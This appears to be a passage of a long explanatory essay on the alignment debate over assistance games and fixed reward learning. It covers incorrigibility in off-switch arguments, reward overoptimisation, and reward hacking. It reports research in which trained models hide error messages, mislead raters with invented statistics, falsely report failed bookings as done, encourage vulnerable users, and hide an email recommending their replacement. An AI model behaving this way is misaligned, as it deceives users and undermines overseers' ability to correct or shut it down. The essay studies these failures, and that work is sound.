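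| It foresees this and resists in advance | It needs to plan ahead, but not necessarily better than people do |
| It succeeds in staying on | Yes, in influence |

If leaving the phone by the chair gains or loses the same amount depending on what Ruth values, the off-switch calculation implies that a robot with odds of 65,536 to 1 on its view of her values should defer to her only if she errs less than once in about 65,000 decisions. No real person is that reliable. The robot is therefore incorrigible in the formal sense, but it isn't clever, and Ruth can still unplug it.

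c depends on the gap in ability and on the machine's goal. If people shut the machine down and then repair and restart it, or build a better one, they would achieve far more than they could unaided, and c might exceed 95%. This strengthens the case for accepting shutdown, provided that the new machine would pursue what the old one values. But the old machine measures the outcome by its own theories of what is valuable. If these all involve paperclips or staples, it expects a repaired successor to produce almost nothing of value, and c is close to zero however capable people become.

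The last step on the list also needs care, because a coherent machine can't predict that it will end up wrong about people. It can still predict that it will know more later, which is all the argument requires. People who foresee that it will end up with paperclips know something about its design that is missing from its prior.

### Replies

Russell's main reply to Alexander was that the paperclip example assumes its conclusion. The AI in the example is certain that people want the universe filled with one of three products, which is possible only if its designers gave every other possibility zero probability. The example therefore shows only that a machine with a fixed and wrong objective has an incentive to avoid being switched off, which nobody disputes.

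Some defenders of assistance go further and argue that updated deference is not a separate problem. They assume that the machine's set of possible reward functions includes the true one, with a probability above zero. The machine then resists shutdown because it believes that shutdown would be bad for people. If it is right, people should be glad that it resists. If it is wrong, it has made a mistake about the world, and more capable machines should make fewer such mistakes.

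The weak point is the word "mistake", because what counts as a mistake depends partly on how the machine's designers linked evidence to reward, and better predictions don't test that link. The phone robot's set of hypotheses included the truth, at 50% probability, and the robot still got it wrong. A very broad prior, such as one over all possible computer programs, would probably include the truth, but it wouldn't determine how much the evidence from a given evening should favor one program over another.

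A related reply is that a reasoner should look for new theories when it meets strong evidence against its current ones, and that a machine too rigid to do so would also be too poor a scientist to be dangerous. This is a good reply to any error that shows up as a failed prediction. A capable machine would probably discover the pull of the phone, since psychologists have, and it would drop the model in which people do what they value on 80% of evenings. But it might still treat the pull as part of what Ruth wants instead of as a fault in her behaviour, because both descriptions predict the same evenings.

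Russell also disputed that assistance merely replaces the problem of writing down human values with the equally hard problem of writing down a rule for learning them. He said that if somebody asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, giving them an algorithm and a proof that it works is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he thought that unless the rule was perfect, the machine would need correction and nobody would be able to correct it.

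On the off switch, Russell pointed out that the action Yudkowsky's machine is trying to protect is "do nothing, keep observing". He saw no problem if this is guaranteed to be harmless, and if it isn't, the machine has a reason to ask permission. This argument covers only the period of observation, and a machine that values observation mainly for the sake of later action will judge a veto by what it would lose at that later stage.

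Shah accepts that an assistant eventually behaves like a machine with a fixed reward function, but he doesn't see this as a problem. People distrust fixed rewards because they expect designers to get them wrong, and an assistant would take enormous care to get its reward right. In his example, a superintelligent assistant has billions of years in which to improve the universe. It should be willing to spend a thousand years learning one bit about the reward function if there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that the bit would double the value of everything afterwards. A thousand years is a millionth of a billion years, so the expected gain equals the loss at that probability.

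The calculation depends on the long horizon. A robot with a five-hour evening ahead should spend ten minutes on a question only if the answer has more than about a 3% chance of doubling the evening's value.

It also relies on the machine's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and Shah's claim assumes that the model is correctly specified. Suppose the phone robot has a billion years ahead of it, and discovering that Ruth prefers reading would double the value of all of them. After 20 evenings, it puts the chance of that discovery at about 1 in 65,000, so it should be willing to spend a thousand years checking. After 30 evenings, 21 of them on the phone, it puts the chance at about 1 in 17 million, and a thousand years of checking is no longer worthwhile. If checking took only an hour, 60 evenings of misread evidence in the same proportions would be enough to make even that hour not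 worth spending.

### How wrong a model can safely be

The remaining dispute is about safety margins. Alexander suggested that the argument applies even if the machine's final reward function differs from the true one by only 1% or 0.1%. Russell replied that if maximising a slightly wrong function gives people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they are probably still far better off than they would be alone. Yudkowsky doubted anyone will get that close. He thinks every learning rule people currently know how to state would produce a reward function so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

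They mean different things by a small difference. Suppose a robot has ten units of effort to divide between Ruth's health and her friendships, but its designer left friendships out of its model of her. The robot will put all ten units into health. If a unit spent on friendship adds a thousandth as much value as a unit spent on health, she loses nothing, because all the effort belonged in health. If the two multiply, an even split is worth 5 × 5 = 25 and the robot's plan is worth 10 × 0 = 0. Russell's 99.9% describes the outcome, so his conclusion follows from it almost by definition. But designers control the model, and a model with a nearly correct list of features can still produce a worthless outcome.

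In the multiplying case, the damage also depends on how much the robot can change. A weak robot that can move only one unit away from an even split gives Ruth 6 × 4 = 24, a loss of 4%, while a robot that can move all five units gives her 10 × 0 = 0. Tests on weak assistants may therefore be poor evidence of whether the same model is good enough for a strong one.

Shah agrees that assistance may leave little margin for error, but he questions whether a slightly wrong human model would lead to catastrophe. He argues that people give plenty of evidence that they don't want to be murdered, and that a machine would fail to learn this only if its model were badly wrong. One commenter is less confident about machines that learn only from goal-directed behaviour. Such a machine has to rank distant futures by how they bear on what people do today, and nobody today is writing a short program that would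 bring about utopia. Small changes to the human model could therefore change the ranking a lot. The commenter also doubts that other sources of evidence would be easy to use, since words are vague and people can compare two futures only if they have the right information about them.

Shah answered that a realistic assistant would also learn from what people say, and people can tell it that some futures are terrible. He granted that a machine can't trust everything people say, but he thought enough work on the human model could plausibly lead to acceptable outcomes. I think Shah has the better case on outcomes that people can easily describe and have often condemned. The commenter's worry applies to outcomes that don't fit that description, and a much more capable machine could bring about more of them.

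Christiano, who defended CIRL against the charge of manipulation, considers fully updated deference a good argument that uncertainty about rewards doesn't spare designers the hard part of learning values. After talking with Russell, Christiano understood him to hope that cognitive science can keep pace with AI, so that people always have a model of humans good enough for the AI systems they have. Christiano found this plausible mostly as a brief stopgap, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science.

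Other designers prefer that obedience not depend on the human model at all. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi builds the machine's objective from five separate parts: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and a bounded task reward. The weights are far enough apart that no gain in a lower-ranked part can offset a loss in a higher one. If ignoring Ruth loses 1,000 under the deference part and no task can earn more than 30, the robot obeys even at odds of 65,536 to 1. Nayebi claims a proof of exact obedience in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, with guarantees for longer games.

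This is closer to what Carey asked for, because the robot no longer weighs its confidence about Ruth's wishes against her commands. The designers have to define deference and low impact correctly instead. The robot still leaves the phone beside her chair until she tells it to stop.

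## What trained assistants have shown

Most of the robots so far have been worked examples or programs in tiny simulations. Shah and colleagues compared the two designs in environments small enough to solve, and other early assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, then tested it with people.

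### Building a house from a hidden blueprint

In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees the grid and everything the person does, but not the blueprint, which plays the role of θ. Either player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. Each correct change to the grid earns the pair +1 and each wrong one −1.

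If the assistant assigns probability p to a block belonging somewhere, the expected reward for placing it there is 2p − 1, so it should place the block once p exceeds one half. The assistant needs to know little about the blueprint to dig out the foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Its reward was noisy, because it also depended on what the person did and because even a good guess about the blueprint sometimes lost a point. Early in training, the assistant learned most clearly that placing and breaking blocks usually went wrong.

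PPO did slightly better when the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal for placing the right ones. They warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous. If a wall is missing ten obvious blocks, the shared reward is 10 whoever places them. Under the changed reward, the assistant gets 10 only if it places them all, so it could gain by keeping the person away from the wall.

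### Planning around a person's next move

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with search. AlphaZero looks ahead by using the rules to work out what each move does, but the assistant can't do this because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero therefore trains its network to predict, from the history of the game, what the person will do next and how likely each type of block is at each location in the blueprint. The network also uses this history to estimate which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.

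To choose an action, the assistant simulates many possible continuations. In each one, it

- picks a promising action of its own and draws a human action from its predictions;
- adds both to the history h, which gives a new history h′;
- estimates the reward by averaging over what it would then believe about the blueprint;
- continues from h′, and finally credits its first action with the total.

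The estimated reward in the third step is

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\; \hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

Because h′ includes the person's simulated move, the assistant can base its plans on what it expects to learn, as the pie robot did when it made the crust first.

A household robot never observes θ, but AssistanceZero can learn from its true value in training because the researchers choose each blueprint themselves. They can do this only because the person is simulated, so what the network learns about people is only as accurate as the simulation.

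Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants over 1,000 games with houses that had not appeared in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the changed reward and extra signal | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
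| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

In a separate test, a version whose network had no memory of earlier moves built nothing useful on balance. The full assistant's help therefore depends on evidence it gathers during the game.

### Choosing a simulated person

The researchers built eight simulated people and compared them with real players. Two pursued the reward as well as they could, and one of these approximated the Boltzmann model. Three imitated five people, who were recorded playing 18 games in total, half alone and half with help from an experienced player. The other three combined imitation with search, a method called piKL.

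| Simulated person | Error in predicting real players' moves | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, trained with PPO (roughly Boltzmann) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of all the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation of all the recordings, with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The error is the cross entropy, which is higher when a model gives less probability to what people did. The reward-seeking models built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Pure imitation predicted people's actions best but built too slowly because small mistakes accumulated. Imitation with search came close to real players on both prediction error and building speed. It also tended to produce the best assistants, while the reward-seeking models produced the worst.

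This is a reason for caution about the theory, much of which relies on the Boltzmann model. It is also encouraging, because 18 recorded games were enough to build a useful alternative, at least for a task where everyone can see exactly what counts as finished.

### Sixteen players and four conditions

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two imitation-trained assistants, using the best simulated person. The first learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The second was the same assistant trained further to copy a human expert assistant, which resembles the first stage of RLHF. These two built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%. AssistanceZero saved the simulated person about 65 of 245 actions, and the others saved four or five.

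The comparison leaves out the reward-learning stage of RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that raters would have had to judge single actions, more than half of which are movement, and that it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. The experiment therefore shows that assistance can beat imitation, but it doesn't compare assistance with fixed reward learning.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the expert-copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, giving the copying assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

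The claimed advantage with the clearest evidence is learning while acting. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one extra block, the assistant broke the others. When a player outlined a foundation, the assistant dug out the rest. It also kept updating its estimate of the blueprint throughout the game, so its uncertainty lasted into deployment.

In the game, the assistant couldn't ask questions in words and the player had no off switch, so the results provide little evidence about the other two advantages. Laidlaw and colleagues also propose a version for language models, in which one model plays a user with a task and another judges whether the conversation completed it. Training on whole conversations would give the assistant an incentive to ask clarifying questions. In a coding version, tests hidden from the user would give it an incentive to look for bugs the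 user hadn't noticed.

### What a pair can be sure of learning

AssistanceZero's results come from one game, and nothing guarantees similar ones elsewhere. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a guarantee for a much simpler kind of game that a pair plays over and over. In each round t, the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both see the reward r. Assistance regret compares the pair's score with a fraction α of the best score possible in hindsight:

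$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H^*,\, \pi_A^*} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^*, \pi_A^*; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

At α = 1, the learners' benchmark is the full score of the best fixed pair of policies. The paper's guarantee is for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would have averaged 0.9 per round, the learners' average eventually reaches at least about 0.57.

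To see why the guarantee stops there, suppose Ruth's robot can cook three soups, and Ruth is in each of six moods equally often. Leek soup suits moods 1 to 3, tomato suits 4 to 6, and mushroom suits 2 to 5. Ruth can ring a bell once or twice, so she and the robot have to settle on two soups. Leek and tomato cover all six moods. A quick method would start with mushroom, which suits the most moods, then add one of the others and cover only five.

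Quick methods do fairly well here because extra soups bring diminishing returns. Mushroom alone covers four moods, but it adds only two if leek is already on the menu. But with many soups and signals, finding the best menu becomes a well-known hard problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use that problem to prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 1 − 1/e in every game, unless RP and NP are the same. Most experts believe these two classes of computational problem are different. The limit applies even though the person and the assistant want the same thing. It is a worst case, and particular games may be much easier.

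Learning can also be slow. Over T rounds, the average shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so reducing it tenfold can take 10,000 times as many rounds. If the pair agrees beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a change of plan through a sequence of actions, it takes 100 times as many.

In this method, the person computes a plan for both players, follows her half, and rarely changes it, while the assistant adapts quickly. It learns from the rewards which response to each of her actions works best.

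These are strong assumptions about Ruth, who would have to run a learning algorithm and let the robot see exactly how much she enjoyed each bowl. A robot that sees the true reward after every round has a much easier job than one that must infer it from her behaviour.

The guarantee also fails if an adversary picks each preference in response to play, as in the game with three preferences and two signals. When there are more preferences than the m signals available, some games force a loss of at least (m − 1)/(2m + 2) per round, or 0.4 with nine signals. The two players choose independently given the history, so the adversary can always find a preference that they will get right at most half the time. Extra signals raise the score that was possible in hindsight, but the adversary can still find such a preference.

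### Helping without inferring a goal

Other researchers avoid inferring the reward at all. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues train an assistant to increase the person's *empowerment*, meaning how much her actions influence what happens later. They measure it by the mutual information between her action and a future state s⁺:

$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right]$$

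Suppose Ruth stands in a hall with two doors and tries each half the time. A box blocks one door, so she ends up in the same room whichever she tries, and her empowerment is 0 bits. The robot can move the box to help her without knowing where she wants to go. Her choice then decides which room she enters, and her empowerment is 1 bit.

In practice, the assistant trains two predictors of future states, one that sees the person's action and one that doesn't. The difference between their predictions becomes the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. Its designers tested it with simulated people in a grid with movable obstacles and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. It beat an earlier empowerment method on all but the easiest grid. These are the Overcooked scores:

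| Kitchen | Empowerment assistant | Assistant that infers the reward | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The assistant that inferred a reward did no better than a random one in two kitchens and much worse in the third. Because this version of reward inference worked badly, the empowerment assistant beating it doesn't show that empowerment is better than a good version of reward inference.

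Without a reward model, the assistant avoids some of the problems described in earlier sections. It never settles on a wrong θ, and it has no estimate of her wishes to protect from correction. But it still assumes that more influence over the future is good for her. The paper proves a link between empowerment and reward only on average, for people who follow the Boltzmann model and whose goals are spread evenly over all possible states. It gives the example of a family deciding to have a child, which reduces their choice of holidays. An assistant that maximised their options might try to stop them.

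The measure also depends on how varied her behaviour is. If Ruth takes the left door 90% of the time, moving the box is worth only 0.47 bits. If she always takes the left door, her action carries no information, and moving the box is worth nothing unless her choices beyond it are more varied. A robot that could influence her habits might raise its score by making her less predictable.

### Code completion that knows when to stop

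*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming. The assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. To create training examples, a language model estimates how likely each piece of text in an existing program was, given the text before it. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold.

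If the next five pieces have probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, the first four have a combined probability of 0.83 and all five have 0.25. With a threshold of 0.80, close to the one in the simulations, the assistant writes four pieces and leaves the fifth to the programmer.

The assistants were trained on 4,138 programming problems with solutions written by a language model, without human feedback. The simulated tests used 554 competition problems and another language model as the programmer. The smallest assistant had more than double the success rate of the strongest alternative, which was either a form of imitation or an untrained model.

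Eighteen people then tried one of these assistants and an untrained model limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which.

| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
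| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Judging by these averages, people accepted slightly fewer suggestions from the empowerment assistant, about 17 compared with 21. But it showed only about a third as much text, and people seem to have preferred fewer interruptions.

The coding assistant treats any predictable decision as safe to make on its own. It applies the same confidence threshold to naming a variable as to running a command that deletes files, whereas Alice's robot weighed its confidence against the loss from making the wrong pie.

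The assumption also becomes less safe as machines get better at predicting people. Ellis and colleagues deliberately hid the problem statement from the model that estimated probabilities. With the statement, or with a stronger model, more of the program would look predictable, and the assistant would learn to leave less of it to the programmer, or none if the model could predict her perfectly.

### Learned programs that only look like assistants

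Shah considers assistance games a great framework, but he doesn't expect them to work as a solution if very capable AI comes from scaling up deep learning. In a comment on the post *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, he explained that training searches a huge number of possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds does the thinking. The safety arguments apply only if that program is itself uncertain about what people want and learns from what they do. But training only constrains how the program behaves on the training inputs. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs, and only some of them reason like an assistant.

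In the Minecraft game, one program might keep an estimate of the blueprint and reduce the wall's estimated height when the player breaks a block at the top. Another might follow the rule "when the player breaks a block, break the rest of the row". Both would correct a wall that is too high, but if the player broke a block to make a window, the second would knock out the rest of the row.

AssistanceZero partly answers this objection because it predicts the blueprint separately and uses that prediction in its search. Engineers can read the prediction during a game and compare it with what the assistant does. But the assistant did just as well when it chose actions without searching, and then the design doesn't force it to use the prediction. The same network produces the prediction and chooses the actions, so both probably draw on similar information, but good scores alone can't prove that.

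Another answer to the same post said that nobody has a satisfactory model of how preferences relate to what a machine observes, and that inference becomes impractical in large environments. AssistanceZero makes progress on the inference problem by training a network to approximate the inference. It gets around the lack of a satisfactory model by using simulated people whose goals the researchers already know.

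Shah's objection matters most when a machine becomes much more capable than the people it helps, because it will then face situations unlike those in training. An assistant that has always accepted corrections might treat them as evidence, or it might accept them only because doing so earned reward while people could still enforce them.

### The missing capability gap

None of these experiments gave the assistant a large advantage over its partner. AssistanceZero saw the same grid as its partner, knew less about the goal, and received lower ratings than a human expert. In the coding tests, the assistants were language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, smaller than the 27- and 70-billion-parameter models that simulated the programmers. In the cooking game, the assistants and their partners could all see the whole kitchen. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list assistants with private information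 as a direction for future work.

The experiments also gave the assistants no way to change what the person wanted. The coding assistant could mislead a programmer with code that looked right, and Ellis and colleagues saw that measuring only how often she accepted suggestions would reward misleading code. They therefore also measured whether the finished program passed its tests and how much the programmer had to read and write. But those tests stayed the same whatever the assistant did, as did the blueprint in Minecraft.

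Researchers could adapt the Minecraft game by letting the assistant alter the blueprint that its partner sees. If the assistant were scored on the current blueprint, it could make any house count as finished immediately by changing the blueprint to match whatever was already on the grid. It would have no reason to swap in an easier blueprint if it were scored on the original, because the swap would lead its partner to build the wrong house.

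## How fixed reward learning fares under the same objections

Scoring the Minecraft assistant on the original blueprint would freeze its reward. Fixed reward learning also freezes everything a machine has learned about a person once the learning stage ends, so nothing Ruth later says or comes to want can change what counts as success.

Suppose the garden robot's frozen reward gives 4 for cleaning the pond and 0 for trimming the hedge. If the robot showed Ruth pictures of hedges for a month, it might change her mind completely, but it would still earn nothing for trimming the hedge, so it has no reason to show them.

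This protection holds however badly the robot misunderstands Ruth. An assistant with an incoherent model of her may expect to gain from asking misleading questions, but the frozen robot never does.

Everitt and colleagues describe a similar design, in which an agent judges every plan by its current reward function and ignores that the function might change. Under reasonable assumptions, this agent has no reason to tamper with its reward. They also consider isolating or encrypting the process that produces the reward, but doubt that this would keep working as agents become more capable.

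Freezing the reward removes the robot's reason to change Ruth's feedback, but it can still have reasons to interfere with her in other ways. If its frozen reward favours recycling and she keeps taking sheets back out, it has a reason to lock the bin. It also has no reason to ask her anything unless the designers reward questions directly. That reward would then determine how often it asks, which may have little to do with how useful her answers are.

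### What optimisation does to a frozen error

A fixed reward keeps any mistakes it contains, and a machine that searches hard for high scores is likely to exploit them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained proxy reward models on its judgements. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

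They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, which grows as the model's answers become less like those it gave before this training. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning roughly follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold reward peaks at about 1.4 when d is 2.7, is back to zero at 7.4, and has fallen to −1.5 by 10. *Overoptimisation* is the part of the curve where more training makes the result worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve fits methods that train no separate reward model, so leaving it out doesn't solve the problem.

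Collecting more feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that M comparisons and a divergence of at most K can improve the average answer by no more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

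where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Even with p = 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

They tested the prediction over the same range of data, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, although log M fitted almost as well. They recommend increasing the budget K in step with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. They haven't tested the law with human raters.

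The harm an error does depends on what the machine can bring about. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that manages a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent would probably not get either change accepted.

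They prove that a fixed objective based on outcomes is safe for a very capable agent only if it contains enough information about what people want. Suppose that, on people's true scale, the lowest acceptable score is 0.5 and an agent optimising an arbitrary objective would score about 0.01. If the agent can bring about any particular outcome with a probability of at most one in a million, a safe objective needs at least 2.3 million bits of information about people's preferences, and each comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit.

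The theorem assumes that one can learn nothing from the value of one outcome about the value of any other. This is too pessimistic about ordinary preferences, since someone who hates one blackout will probably hate the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the amount of information needed could still be too large to be practical. To address this, they suggest limiting the agent's capabilities or continuing to learn people's preferences online, as an assistant does.

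### When raters see only part of the work

Raters can't correct behaviour they don't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the rater sees only part of what happened, using the example of an agent that installs software and can hide error messages.

Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, failure −4 and doing nothing 0. Hiding errors subtracts 1 whether the installation succeeds or fails, since it makes later faults harder to trace. The rater sees only a log, and she scores a success message at 6 and an error message at −4. If the log doesn't mention the program, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, worth −5, and an 80% chance that it did nothing, so she scores the log at −1.

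| What the agent does | True average value | Average score from the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −1 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.5 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. To prevent this, the rater would have to think a hidden failure was more than 80% likely whenever the log showed no output. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on their own version of the example, the agents' behaviour changed at the threshold the theory predicted.

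Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when the trained policy scores higher than the best policy and makes the rater overestimate its results by more. In *overjustification*, the agent sacrifices real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. For example, a doctoral student might spend the whole weekly meeting with an adviser on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF favours a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, the favoured policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that a given state of the world always looks the same to the rater.

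Designers can try to correct for what the rater can't see. In four small tests, this correction produced the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the other test because a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so her comparisons can't reveal how much she minds the hiding, no matter how many she makes.

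In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Correct judgements earned higher pay.

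| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward learned from general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became more convincing but barely more accurate. They supported wrong answers with invented statistics and wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, so the original rewards probably caused the problem.

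Each reward was fixed before training, and the models received no live feedback from the evaluators. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward that the evaluators shared. A fixed reward can therefore produce a model that misleads people even though the model gains nothing by changing their feedback.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

The same thing happens when raters prefer to hear that they are right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how optimisation turns a small bias of this kind into a large one. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

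$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where r is the frozen reward and β now measures how strongly training pushes towards it. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 20% of the time. If every agreeing answer earns 1 more than every correcting answer, agreement rises to 40% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 3. If correcting answers earn 1 more, agreement falls to about 1% at β = 3.

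Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour replies that agree with a user who pushes for a wrong answer to a factual question. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the others.

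Designers could subtract a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs. In the example, a penalty of 1 would cancel the bias and leave agreement at the original 20%. But training would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and strong optimisation could exploit the detector's errors too.

### How retraining brings the incentive back

Developers who find such faults will want to collect new feedback and retrain. Suppose they relearn the garden robot's reward from Ruth every month and look for the policy that scores highest over a year. The robot can clean the pond every month, or it can spend the first month showing her pictures of hedges and trim the hedge for the other eleven.

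| Reward used for scoring | Clean the pond | Change her mind, then trim the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the start | 12 × 4 = 48 | 0 |
| Relearned from Ruth every month | 12 × 4 = 48 | 11 × 10 = 110 |

Freezing the reward within each month doesn't help if the robot, or the developers' search for a good policy, takes later months into account. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term *feedback tampering* for influencing the users who train a learned reward model.

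The same problem can arise without any planning. Suppose that when a job fails, the robot admits it 99% of the time and otherwise claims that the job is done. Ruth approves of 20% of the admissions but 90% of the false claims, because she rarely checks. If each round of training only makes the robot copy its approved replies in proportion to how often they occurred, the share of false claims rises from 1% to 4%, then 17%, 48%, 81% and 95%.

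*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in simulations. The researchers repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users and retrained a safety-trained chatbot on them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, encourage harmful habits and agree with extreme political views.

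In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the difference.

Adding safety data improved the chatbot's scores on those standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training mix. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations often helped, but in the booking task it only replaced the lies with attempts to talk users out of booking.

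*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds of retraining, as the reward models came closer to the benchmark's true preferences. The gains shrank with each round, though, and some setups never recovered from early mistakes. The feedback probably explains the difference from Williams and colleagues' results. Sound new ratings can correct a reward model, but each round reinforces the fault if the machine can earn good ratings by misleading people.

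Recent models sometimes game their evaluations even when they are not being trained. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models such as Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 in eight settings. One checks whether a customer-service model sends its rating link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones. Another checks whether an email assistant hides a message that recommends replacing it. Every frontier model tested gamed the evaluation at least some of the time in most settings.

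In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning increased the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The ratings in these tests didn't change the models, so in theory a frozen agent would gain nothing by using them to influence later training. But a trained model may still act in ways that earn good ratings because similar behaviour earned reward before.

### Comparing the two designs

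| Objection | Frozen reward | Assistance |
|---|---|---|
| The machine steers the evidence | Gains nothing until retraining counts | Gains nothing for its own beliefs if its model is coherent |
| The person's preferences change | Keeps serving the old ones | Assumes they never changed, or may gain by changing them |
| The machine has private knowledge | May pursue what looked good to raters | Pursues what is good for the person, sometimes by hiding things |
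| The human model is wrong | Keeps the same error until someone revises it | Later evidence can correct the error or make it worse |
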